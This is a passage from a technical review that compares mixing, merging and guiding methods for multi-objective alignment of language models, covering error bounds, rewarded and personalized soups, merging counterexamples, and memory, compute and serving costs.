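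Chan and colleagues compared the two products using GPT-2. They combined its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to find people who were both. The token-by-token product gave more probability to "a great guy" and less to "Carl Sagan" than the whole-response product did, because generic opening words suited both prompts. They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-response product but only 0.090 with the token-by-token product. The test used one pair of prompts, chosen to illustrate the problem, and an old, small model.

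Kurennoy and colleagues measured the gap between the token-by-token rule and the exact product for specialists based on Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the average KL divergence from the exact product was at least 0.06, 0.28 and 0.16 nats with helpfulness weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For accuracy and brevity on school mathematics problems, it was at least 0.74, 1.64 and 1.33 nats with the same weights on accuracy. A divergence of 0.28 nats means that the responses the token-by-token rule generates are, on a geometric average, 1.3 times as likely under that rule as under the exact product. At 1.64 nats, they are 5.2 times as likely.

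A program can reduce this error by generating several responses and choosing among them. The token-by-token rule rescales the product at each step, and the total before rescaling measures how much the specialists agree on the next token. Multiplying these totals along a response gives ρ, which is 1 for responses beginning with "Perhaps" and 0.6 for those beginning with "Sure". Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction that starts with one response and considers the others in turn. It always switches to a response with a higher ρ, and otherwise switches with a probability equal to the new ρ divided by the old one. One additional response lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.625 to 0.531.

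On the mathematics problems, choosing among three responses raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point and shortened the answers by 11 to 26 tokens. On helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing among 17 responses slightly increased harmlessness and reduced helpfulness, and the weighted score fell at two of the three weightings. A closer match to the target does not necessarily raise that score, because the target also includes the KL penalty and real specialists are not exactly optimal. The token-by-token error may therefore matter little to a developer who cares only about average reward.

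The correction can only return responses that the program generated. When Kurennoy and colleagues joined many copies of their example into one long response, the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grew exponentially with the response's length. Chan and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses at once and periodically replaces low-weight ones with copies of high-weight ones. The result approaches the exact product as the number of partial responses grows. One could also train a model to estimate F from an unfinished response, but this requires the kind of value model that mixing was meant to avoid.

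### Imperfect specialists

Real specialists only approximate the optimum for their rewards. Shi and colleagues give a bound on the resulting loss for the KL penalty:

$$V^*-V\;\le\;2\exp(C)\,L$$

V is the mixed model's value, its average weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and V* is the highest possible value. In the proof, the difference between them is expressed in units of β, so multiplying it by β gives the loss in reward. L is the largest gap, over all prompts and responses, between the log-probabilities that a specialist and the ideal specialist assign to the same response. C is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the base model to any actual or ideal specialist.

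The bound confirms that mixing nearly perfect specialists gives a nearly perfect result, but it is of little use for real ones. L depends on the worst response, however rarely the model writes it, and errors add up over tokens. If a specialist's log-probabilities are off by 0.05 per token in the same direction, L is 10 for a response of 200 tokens. With C = 1, the bound is 54, far too large to rule out a bad mixture. The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. An error of at most L in every log-probability changes the log of the weighted product and the log of its normalising constant by at most L each, so the loss is at most 2L, which is still 20 in the example. Both bounds apply to the exact product for whole responses, so they exclude the error from mixing token by token.

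A more practical guarantee would need only a small average error for each specialist, but Kurennoy and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible without further conditions. The following numbers come from their construction, with equal weights:

| Response | Actual specialist 1 | Actual specialist 2 | Ideal specialist 1 | Ideal specialist 2 | Actual mixture | Ideal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
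| 1 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.83 | 0.000005 |

Each specialist gives its most likely response 99% of the time, which is the correct rate, and its probabilities are wrong only for responses that it gives at most 1% of the time. Yet the mixture gives response 3 in 83% of cases, when it should almost never do so. Compromise responses are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because a specialist rarely writes them, so training has little effect on their probabilities, but the mixture may depend heavily on those probabilities. Kurennoy and colleagues prove a bound based on average errors, which becomes useful if no specialist gives a response a much lower probability than the mixture does.

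### Conditions of use

Multiplying next-token probabilities requires specialists that divide text into the same tokens. They need not have the same architecture or size. For example, Shi and colleagues combined two 13-billion-parameter models with one of 7 billion. Chan and colleagues avoid the tokenizer requirement by converting every model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit that all text shares.

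The guarantee also requires all the specialists to come from the same base model. If their base models differ, a weighted product of those models replaces the single π_base. The output may still be good, but it is no longer optimal for the original goal. Shi and colleagues also mix models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They assume that this training implicitly maximises some reward with a KL penalty. Nobody specified that reward, so its scale relative to the other objectives is unknown.

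The specialists should also have the same β. A specialist's log-ratio is its reward divided by its own β, so a smaller β gives an objective more influence. If the helpfulness specialist has β = 0.1 and the harmlessness specialist has β = 0.2, equal exponents make helpfulness count twice as much as harmlessness. A developer who knows both values can correct this by making each exponent proportional to w_i β_i. With equal weights, the exponents are 1/3 for helpfulness and 2/3 for harmlessness, and the mixture is exactly the target for β = 0.15. The correction is less reliable if training stopped early, because the specialist may then be closer to the base model than its nominal β implies.

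## How are the weights of aligned models merged, and when does it fail?

Rame and colleagues call their merging recipe rewarded soups. The specialists share a starting point and differ only in the reward used to train them. The developer multiplies each specialist's parameters by a coefficient λ_i and adds the results. Like preference weights, the coefficients are never negative and sum to one:

$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

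Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters. Researchers call the difference θ_i − θ_base a task vector, and the second form of the equation adds a weighted average of the task vectors to the base model. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.40 in the harmlessness specialist. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, its value in the merged model is 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.64.

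If the specialists are LoRA adapters, each task vector is a product of two thin matrices, BA. The developer should average the products. Averaging the B and A matrices separately gives a different model, because the result includes one specialist's B multiplied by the other's A.

In an image-captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, setting λ to the preference weights w came close to the best available λ, as did choosing λ by testing on sample inputs.

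### The two hypotheses

Averaging the parameters of two arbitrary networks usually ruins both, even if each works well. Merging therefore needs a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that performance holds up along the straight line between two models in parameter space. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, measures departures from it by the loss barrier, the largest increase in loss along that line. Rame and colleagues extend the idea to several rewards. Their first hypothesis is that, for every reward R_k and every choice of coefficients,

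$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

Suppose the helpfulness specialist scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while the harmlessness specialist scores 0 and 1. To meet the requirement, the model halfway between them must score at least the average of the two specialists on each objective, which is 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. This is a modest requirement, since a developer could get those averages without merging by sending each request to one of the two specialists at random.

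The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the merged models form the Pareto front of all models that the same training procedure could produce. If this is true, then for every w some λ is optimal, although λ need not equal w.

### The argument from quadratic rewards

Rame and colleagues support both hypotheses with a simplified model in which each reward is highest at its own specialist and falls with the squared distance from it:

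$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\,\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2$$

The number η_i says how steeply the reward falls. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum of rewards to zero gives its maximum:

$$\theta^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\eta_i}$$

This is an average of the specialists, so merging can reach the optimum for any w. But the best coefficients are proportional to w_i η_i, so they equal w only if all the rewards are equally steep. If the harmlessness reward falls four times as steeply as the helpfulness reward, a user who weights the two rewards equally needs coefficients of 0.2 for the helpfulness specialist and 0.8 for the harmlessness one.

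In a real network, some parameters matter more for one reward than for another. Each parameter then has its own best coefficient, but merging applies the same one to all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two rewards, assuming that the parameters do not interact. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness for any parameter, and let Δ be the reward that each specialist would lose on its own objective if the other specialist replaced it. With equal preference weights and the same Δ for both, the bound simplifies to

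$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero if M = 1, at most 2.8% of Δ if M = 2 and at most 17% if M = 10. These figures assume that the developer has found the best λ and that the rewards are quadratic, which is a reasonable approximation only in a small region around the specialists.

### An example where averaging misses the optimum

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, show the effect with a "model" that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

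$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The rewards are equally steep in x, but the second is four times as steep in y. The first specialist is at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). With equal preference weights, the candidates compare as follows:

| Model | (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second specialist | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
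| Merged, λ = (1/2, 1/2) | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Merged, λ = (2/7, 5/7) | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

Setting λ = w gives (2, 0) and a weighted reward of −3.5, which is 0.9 below the optimum of −2.6. Searching for a better λ raises the reward by about 0.64. No average of the two specialists can recover the remaining 0.26, because the optimum does not lie on the line between them.

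The first hypothesis still holds here, because the rewards at (2, 0), −2 and −5, are well above the specialists' averages of −4 and −10. A developer who finds no barrier between two specialists therefore knows that merging is safe, but not that it gives the best compromise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues respond by training each specialist on a blend of the rewards, a method they call Bone Soup.

### Rewarded soups on LLaMA-7B

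Rame and colleagues tested whether real language models behave like the simplified one. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to follow instructions, then trained LoRA specialists from it with PPO. They compared the merged specialists with models retrained on weighted sums of the rewards.

For summarisation, one reward model assessed completeness and the other assessed whether the summary was faithful to the source. On the researchers' version of hypervolume, lower is better:

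| Task | Merging | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

With only two training runs per task, merging was about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit. In both cases, the merged models scored above the straight line between the specialists, as the first hypothesis predicts. The results also held for answers to technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, where the researchers compared merging with a single model retrained on the average of the two rewards. In one assistant test, they averaged four specialists.

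These tasks were fairly easy tests of a trade-off. The responses in training were only 16 to 32 tokens long. In the assistant task, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training, so they were unlikely to conflict the way helpfulness and harmlessness do.

Merging seems to work less well when the rewards conflict. In their image experiments, Rame and colleagues found that merging did best against retraining when the rewards were similar. Retraining did better when one captioning reward was METEOR, a metric whose specialist scored worse on the other rewards. Merging also became less effective for image generation when they added a reward inversely related to image quality. They expect worse results for fully opposed rewards, because the specialists would end up further apart and the rewards would differ more in steepness.

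Longer training was less of a problem. It also moves specialists further from the base model, but merging still worked when the researchers doubled the number of passes over the data for news summaries and captions.

### Personalized Soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested merging with directly opposing preferences. They defined three pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or complete answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. A simulated user picks one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations. The researchers trained six specialists with PPO from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and merged the three that matched each user's choices.

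The main comparison was with a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the chosen preferences written in the prompt. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared responses to 50 questions, judging each preference separately. A response won overall if it won on more of the three preferences than it lost.

| Judge | Merged model, average win rate against all methods | Prompted model, average win rate against all methods | Merged model against prompted model |
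|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| People | 55.3% | 58.7% | 43.8% |

GPT-4 ranked the merged model first, but people preferred the prompted one. GPT-4 had also labelled the training comparisons for both methods, so this alone does not explain why the rankings differ. GPT-4's 53.0% result is not clearly different from 50%, because the 50 questions and eight combinations allow at most 400 comparisons, for which one standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Jang and colleagues used the same 50 questions to choose which version of each trained model to test, which could inflate those models' scores.

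Both judges preferred the merged model to the untuned Tulu-7B and to a model fine-tuned on examples of all six preferences. Merging can therefore combine opposing kinds of specialist, but training on the combinations seems to work better, based on the human judgements. Each preference was either on or off, so the experiment did not test intermediate strengths. Personalisation also reduced general helpfulness, on which GPT-4 rated a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback highest.

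### When merging equals mixing

A language model's last step is usually linear. It multiplies a vector h, which summarises the text so far, by a matrix W to produce the logits. If fine-tuning changes only W, all the specialists compute the same h, and

$$\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i W_i\Big)h=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(W_i h)$$

The merged model's logits are then exactly the weighted average of the specialists' logits. Shi and colleagues point out that merging in this case is identical to multi-objective decoding with a KL penalty. Merging then has the same justification as the product rule, and the developer only has to run one model.

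The equality generally breaks once fine-tuning changes earlier layers too, because the network multiplies the changes together. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that an input of 1 gives an output of ab:

| First specialist (a, b) | Second specialist (a, b) | Average of the outputs | Merged model (a, b) | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | 1.1 | (1.05, 1.05) | 1.1025 |
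| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The specialists in the second row are 20 times as far apart as those in the first, and the gap between merging and mixing is 400 times as large. Rame and colleagues derive the same pattern for networks in general. When two specialists are close, the difference between averaging their parameters and averaging their predictions shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Merging therefore approximates mixing with less computation when the specialists have barely moved from the base model. In Rame and colleagues' captioning test, averaging the predictions still gave better scores, but generating the captions took twice as much computation.

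### No general guarantee

The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. The two specialists behave identically, but their average outputs zero. Shi and colleagues make the same point about attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model computes attention scores by multiplying two sets of values, which it produces with parameter matrices called Q and K. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves every score unchanged. If two specialists differ only in that both signs are reversed, merging them multiplies the scores by (λ₁ − λ₂)². With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores shrink to 36% of their original size. With equal coefficients, they are all zero, and the layer draws equally on every token.

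To demonstrate this, Shi and colleagues trained two specialists from T5-large, an older Google model, one for relevance and one for factuality. Merging the two worked about as well as mixing them. They then flipped the signs of Q and K in one specialist's last two layers, which did not change its responses. This made merging noticeably worse but did not affect mixing, which uses only the specialists' predictions.

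Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared base model is unlikely to reverse the signs of whole matrices, but the example mainly shows that the specialists' behaviour does not determine whether merging will work. Two specialists with excellent scores may merge badly, so a developer has to test the merged model.

Shi and colleagues also prove that merging can fail for every choice of coefficients. Their Theorem 2 applies to the KL penalty and most of its alternatives. For the KL penalty, the proof uses three responses, three objectives and a base model that gives each response the same probability. Each objective rewards its own response with 1 and the others with 0, and β = 1. The researchers choose the parameters of a two-layer network so that each specialist is optimal but merging produces logits of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

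Suppose the preference weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3:

| Response | Ideal logit | Merged logit, λ = w | Ideal probability | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.321 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.448 | 0.424 |

Adding the same number to all the logits does not change the probabilities, so the merged model would be ideal if its logits were 1/3 apart. The smallest such logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and their square roots give the coefficients needed, which are 0, 0.577 and 0.816. These sum to 1.39, but merging requires coefficients that sum to one. Mixing gives the ideal probabilities exactly because it averages the specialists' logits instead of their parameters.

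The theorem rules out a general guarantee for merging, but it does not show that the loss is large. In this example, the merged model's weighted reward minus its KL penalty is only 0.005 below the maximum. Shi and colleagues also set the parameters by hand, so the proof does not show that fine-tuning from a shared base model would produce such specialists.

Merging is more fragile than mixing when the coefficients fall outside the range 0 to 1. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a model merged with coefficients of 2 and −1 still wrote coherent text. At 3 and −2, the merged model only repeated the word "Start", whereas mixing the models with the same coefficients still produced fluent answers.

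### Do fine-tuned models stay close enough?

The usual reply to these counterexamples is that specialists have more in common than arbitrary networks do. According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), averaging should work because specialists share a long training history and differ only by a short final adaptation, and because large models have many more parameters than they need. This does not guarantee that any given pair will merge safely, as the paper acknowledges. Similarly, the 2026 survey gives a bound on merging loss that is tighter when models are closer together, as they tend to be after fine-tuning from the same checkpoint.

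Merging can fail even when the models start from the same parameters. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a test with two control policies for a simulated running robot. The policies shared initial parameters but had no pre-training, and they learned from two teachers with similar preferences, which weighted the two objectives 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. Every merged policy performed poorly despite the similar preferences, which suggests that pre-training is what keeps specialists compatible.

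Models also merge better after more pre-training. *Diffract* (2026) took models at different stages of pre-training, trained copies further on mathematics, general text, code or instructions, and merged pairs of them. When the starting model had seen 20 billion tokens, merged models performed worse than the straight line between their endpoints. At 400 billion tokens they were roughly on the line, and at 4 trillion they were above it, clearly for a 7-billion-parameter model and slightly for a 1-billion-parameter one. Current models should therefore merge better than older or smaller ones. At every stage and size, however, merging did worse than training one model on a mixture of the data.

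Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) looked for barriers directly in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics solutions. Two runs that differed only in their random seed changed the parameters in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet the loss at the midpoint between the two sets of weights rose by only 0.004. Specialists can therefore merge well even if their task vectors point in different directions.

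The same researchers report a sharp barrier between an adapter trained with DPO and one trained with reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning. Such a barrier would be a concern when merging specialists trained with different algorithms, but the evidence for it is weak. The loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64 on the way to the DPO adapter. The last figure is the DPO adapter's own loss, so these figures include no merged model that is worse than both adapters. The test also measured how likely each model was to give the bare answer immediately after the question. This penalises the DPO adapter for writing out longer solutions, although it was the most accurate of the six, at 93.5% on school mathematics problems. Nikolich and colleagues argue that the barrier remains even after allowing for length.

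Studies disagree on whether models trained with reinforcement learning, like the specialists in rewarded soups, merge well. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), every merging method tried on two models trained with reinforcement learning lowered their performance, while merging improved two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which studied agents trained for coding, tool use and long-context memory, also finds existing methods poorly suited to reinforcement-learning task vectors. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) instead reports that models trained with reinforcement learning merged better than supervised ones, whatever the merging method, training algorithm or base model.

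The specialists' origins may explain part of the disagreement. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines specialists trained on parts of a single benchmark. Their task vectors were nearly perpendicular and interfered little, so more elaborate methods that merge parameter by parameter gave almost the same result as plain averaging. Specialists trained by separate teams for different purposes may be less compatible. Rewarded soups are closer to the single-benchmark case, since one developer trains all the specialists with the same settings.

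Most of these studies merge skills, such as mathematics and coding, and aim to preserve all of them. Merging for alignment aims for a chosen compromise between objectives, so a partial loss on each is acceptable. There is less evidence for this use. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) describes the known cases of linear mode connectivity as few, and cites Rame and colleagues for the case of different rewards. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) adds an example from simulated motion. It merges two specialists, one tuned for adversarial scenarios and the other for realistic ones, and the merged models scored above the straight line between the specialists' scores. Its theorem bounds the loss from merging, but assumes that the rewards are smooth and strongly concave near the specialists, much like the quadratic rewards of Rame and colleagues.

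## How much memory and computation does each method need?

Merging needs the least computation to run. A merged model generates each token with one forward pass (one run of the latest token through the network), however many objectives there are. Mixing needs a forward pass through every specialist model. Guiding needs a pass through the base model and further passes through the guides, and how much computation those take depends on the guides' size and how they score tokens.

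Memory holds the models' parameters and their attention caches. A cache stores the results (called keys and values) that the attention layers computed for earlier tokens, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Specialists compute different keys and values from the same text, so each needs its own cache.

In the table, M is the number of objectives, N is the number of candidates that a guide scores separately, and g is the size of a guide relative to the base model, so a guide half as large has g = 0.5.

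| Method | Passes per token, in units of one base-model pass | Caches per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1 | 1 |
| Mixing | M | M |
| Guiding, one guide per objective, each scoring the whole vocabulary | 1 + Mg | 1 for the base model and M for the guides |
| Guiding, one guide for all objectives | 1 + g | 1 for the base model and 1 for the guide |
| Guiding, N candidate tokens scored separately | 1 + NMg | 1 for the base model and M for the guides, plus a small amount per candidate |
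| Guiding, N alternative blocks of text | N(1 + Mg) | As above, plus the unfinished blocks |

If each guide is as large as the base model, guiding therefore takes M + 1 passes, one more than mixing. The extra pass is for the base model, which always has to run in guiding but cancels out of the formula for mixing. Separate guides need less computation than mixing only if g is below (M − 1)/M, which is one half for two objectives and two thirds for three. A single guide for all objectives that is as large as the base model needs as much computation as mixing for two objectives and less for three or more.

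The same counts apply to the prompt, which every model has to process before the first token appears. Processing a long document therefore takes three times as much computation with three specialists as with one merged model.

### A 7-billion-parameter example

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, and three full specialists take up 42 GB. Adapters are much smaller. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each, and a rank-64 adapter for all of these matrices has about 160 million parameters, or 0.32 GB. The base model and three adapters therefore fit in 15 GB. To reduce the memory demands of mixing, Shi and colleagues used adapters or spread the specialists over several devices.

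Adapters do not shrink the caches. For every token, each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each, which comes to 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then needs 2.1 GB for each model that runs. For three objectives, the totals are:

| Set-up | Passes per token | Parameters | Caches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1 | 14.0 GB | 2.1 GB | 16.1 GB |
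| Mixing, three full specialists | 3 | 42.0 GB | 6.4 GB | 48.4 GB |
| Mixing, three adapters | 3 | 15.0 GB | 6.4 GB | 21.4 GB |
| Guiding, three 7B guides | 4 | 15.0 GB | 8.6 GB | 23.6 GB |
| Guiding, one 7B guide for all objectives | 2 | 14.3 GB | 4.3 GB | 18.6 GB |
| Guiding, three 1.1B guides | 1.5 | 16.5 GB | 2.4 GB | 18.9 GB |

The 7B guides in this example are adapters on the base model itself, which is possible whenever a developer trains the guides from the base model. Lin and colleagues did this in their safety experiment, with much smaller adapters than those in the table. Each adapter was rank 8, covered three matrices per layer, and contained 6.3 million numbers, or 13 MB. The 1.1B guides are adapters on one shared copy of TinyLlama, a small open model.

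With several users, the caches soon take up more memory than the parameters. Eight conversations of 4,096 tokens need 17 GB of cache with a merged model, 52 GB with three specialists and 69 GB with three 7B guides. Many newer models need smaller caches because their attention heads share keys and values. Llama-3-8B, for example, needs about 0.13 MB per token, a quarter as much as Llama-2-7B.

### Measured speeds

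In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the objectives. They do not name the GPU, so the ratios between the methods' speeds are more informative than the speeds themselves.

| Method | Tokens per second | Time per token, relative to the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 24.5 | 1.0 |
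| Mixing (MOD) | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Swiss-Knife, one scorer | 4.83 | 5.1 |
| ARGS | 4.05 | 6.0 |
| Swiss-Knife, three scorers | 2.13 | 11.5 |

Mixing three specialists took three times as long as running one model, as expected from the number of forward passes. A merged model has the same structure as the frozen one, so it should run at about 24.5 tokens per second.

Swiss-Knife is a guiding method that chooses among short pieces of text. A 3-billion-parameter model drafts seven candidates for the next step of the response. One adapter per objective then scores each candidate by how much more likely it is under the adapter than under the base model. The program compares the candidates in pairs and samples one of the better ones. Karmakar and colleagues describe the scoring computation as proportional to the number of candidates, their length and the number of scorers.

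Karmakar and colleagues found that going from one scorer to three raised the method's time per token from 0.21 to 0.47 seconds. Each scorer therefore added about 0.13 seconds, and drafting and everything else took about 0.08. If the pattern continued, five objectives would slow the method to about 1.4 tokens per second. They recommend the method, which had the best overall quality score in their tests, for uses where objectives change often and speed is not the main constraint.

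Three other studies timed guiding methods. The proxy-tuned mixture in the table is Shi and colleagues' extension of proxy-tuning. It applies the changes in several small specialist models to a large model.

| Models and task | Method | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base, one 7B guide or reward model, 128 tokens on an RTX A6000 | GenARM | 7.28 |
| | ARGS, ten candidates | 7.74 |
| | CARDS | 87.09 |
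| | Transfer-Q, ten candidates | 130.53 |
| 7B base, 1.1B guides, three objectives, 512 tokens on an A40 | PARM | 38.96 |
| | GenARM | 48.39 |
| | Proxy-tuned mixture | 58.98 |
| 13B base, 7B guides, three objectives, 128 tokens on an A800 | PARM | 8.69 |
| | UniARM | 8.69 |
| | GenARM | 18.61 |

The RTX A6000 timings come from Xu and colleagues and cover a single objective. ARGS took only 6% longer than GenARM, even though it scores ten candidates and so needs 11 passes instead of two. This is probably because a GPU generating text for one user spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. The card can read at most 768 GB per second, so a 14 GB model takes at least 18 milliseconds per token, or 2.3 seconds for 128 tokens. Once the GPU has read the reward model's parameters, it can score ten candidates together in little more time than one.

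Transfer-Q cannot save time in the same way, because it must generate 20 more tokens, one at a time, after each candidate. It took 18 times as long as GenARM. CARDS, which repeatedly generates short segments until it has one worth keeping, took 12 times as long as GenARM.

On a busy server, the GPU already processes many users' tokens together and has little spare capacity for extra candidates, so the pass counts predict the overhead better. *Merge and Guide* puts the overhead of scoring k candidates with a reward model at nearly k-fold, which is realistic for a full server but too high for a single user.

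A unified guide can save only a little time when the guides are small, as Lin and colleagues' A40 timings show. With three objectives, GenARM took only 1.24 times as long as PARM, because both methods spend most of their time on the 7B base model. The formulas give nearly the same ratio, 1.27: GenARM reads 7 + 3 × 1.1 billion parameters, and PARM reads 7 + 1.1 billion. The paper describes PARM as k times faster than GenARM for k objectives, but that holds only for the guides' share of the work. The proxy-tuned mixture was slower than both, partly because it also runs the small model in its untuned form.

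The number of guides matters more when the guides are larger. Xie and colleagues, who developed UniARM, steered a 13B model with 7B guides on the A800, and GenARM's three guides took 2.14 times as long as a single one. Based on size alone, the ratio would be (13 + 21)/(13 + 7) = 1.7, so the software probably added to the difference. Adapters may be one cause, since they slow generation slightly if the program computes their corrections separately at every step instead of adding them to the model's parameters beforehand.

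The timing studies all ran on a single GPU, where several models usually run one after another. If each of three specialists had its own GPU, mixing could produce a token in roughly the time of one forward pass, although the total computation would stay the same. The GPUs would exchange little data, because one set of logits for Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary is only 64 KB.

### Serving users with different weights

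Generating tokens for many users in one batch saves money because the GPU reads the parameters once for all of them. This works only if the users share a model. With merging, each choice of preference weights gives a different model, so a server with 50 users who all choose differently might lose the benefit of batching altogether.

A developer could store merged models in advance, but covering three objectives with preference weights in steps of 0.1 would take 66 models and 924 GB. Merging on request avoids this storage, but the server has to read all 42 GB of specialists whenever the preference weights change, and it still cannot batch requests from users who want different weights.

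Adapters largely solve the problem. For a layer with base matrix W and input h, the merged model computes

$$\Big(W+\sum_i\lambda_i B_iA_i\Big)h \;=\; Wh+\sum_i\lambda_i\,B_i(A_ih)$$

The two sides are equal, so the server doesn't have to build a merged matrix. It can multiply the whole batch by W, then add the three adapters' corrections, weighted by each user's coefficients. Serving software that handles a different adapter for each request already works much the same way. Each user needs only one pass per token and one cache, and all users share the same 15 GB of parameters.

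With three rank-64 adapters, the corrections add 480 million parameters to the base model's 6.7 billion, which means about 7% more arithmetic. The actual slowdown may be larger because GPUs are less efficient at small multiplications. The method also requires the specialists to be adapters. If a developer has fine-tuned all the parameters, the difference from the base model is generally not a product of two thin matrices, and approximating it as one would change the merged model.

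Karmakar and colleagues found that swapping one adapter for another takes 0.05 milliseconds, which is negligible between requests. But fast swapping is not enough within a batch, because its users need different corrections at the same time.

Mixing avoids this problem because the preference weights enter only after the specialists have computed their logits. All users can share the same three specialists, and the server averages each user's logits separately. If the specialists are adapters, the server can treat them as three requests in one batch and read the base model once. For a single user, mixing could then be almost as fast as merging, although it would still need three caches and three times the arithmetic. The threefold slowdown that Karmakar and colleagues measured suggests their program ran the specialists one after another.

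GenARM is equally easy to batch, since the preference weights only affect how the guides' scores are added up. PARM and UniARM are harder to batch because the preference weights change the guide itself. In PARM, only a 4 by 4 matrix inside each adapter depends on the user. For a 7B guide with adapters on three matrices per layer, that is 1,536 numbers per user, which a server could easily apply separately for each request.

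UniARM (Xie et al.) proposes building the user's scales and shifts into the guide's parameters before generation. This removes the extra computation for one user but creates a different guide for every weighting, just as merging creates a different model. A server with many users would do better to keep the shared guide and apply each user's scales and shifts during generation. These scales and shifts take up about 1.6 MB per user for a 7B guide.

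Averaging the guides also avoids running several of them. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues merge M value models, one per objective, into a single guide. In most of their tests, this gave results close to those of running the value models separately. Merging requires no joint training, but the merged guide again depends on the user's preference weights.

### Training

Merging and mixing use the same M specialists, so a developer who has trained them can use either method, or switch later, without further training. Guiding needs M guides or one joint guide. In Xu and colleagues' tests, training a 7B autoregressive reward model took 12,162 seconds, or 3.4 hours, compared with 11,722 seconds for an ordinary reward model of nearly the same size. Training such a guide can also take fewer resources than training a DPO specialist, because the guide's loss does not use the base model's probabilities.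 Value models need additional computation because the base model has to generate the training responses first.

A joint guide saves storage but does not necessarily reduce training computation. Each training step of PARM uses a batch of comparisons for every objective. In the safety experiment, Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two passes over the data and each GenARM guide for one. If a pass covers every objective's comparisons once, PARM needed about twice as much training computation as the two GenARM guides together. In the experiment with three objectives, where both methods used one pass, the amounts were about equal. UniARM adds a batch with overall labels to every step, which is 50% more data when there are two objectives. For TinyLlama, PARM's adapter contained 1.5 million numbers, while GenARM's three adapters contained 4.6 million in total.

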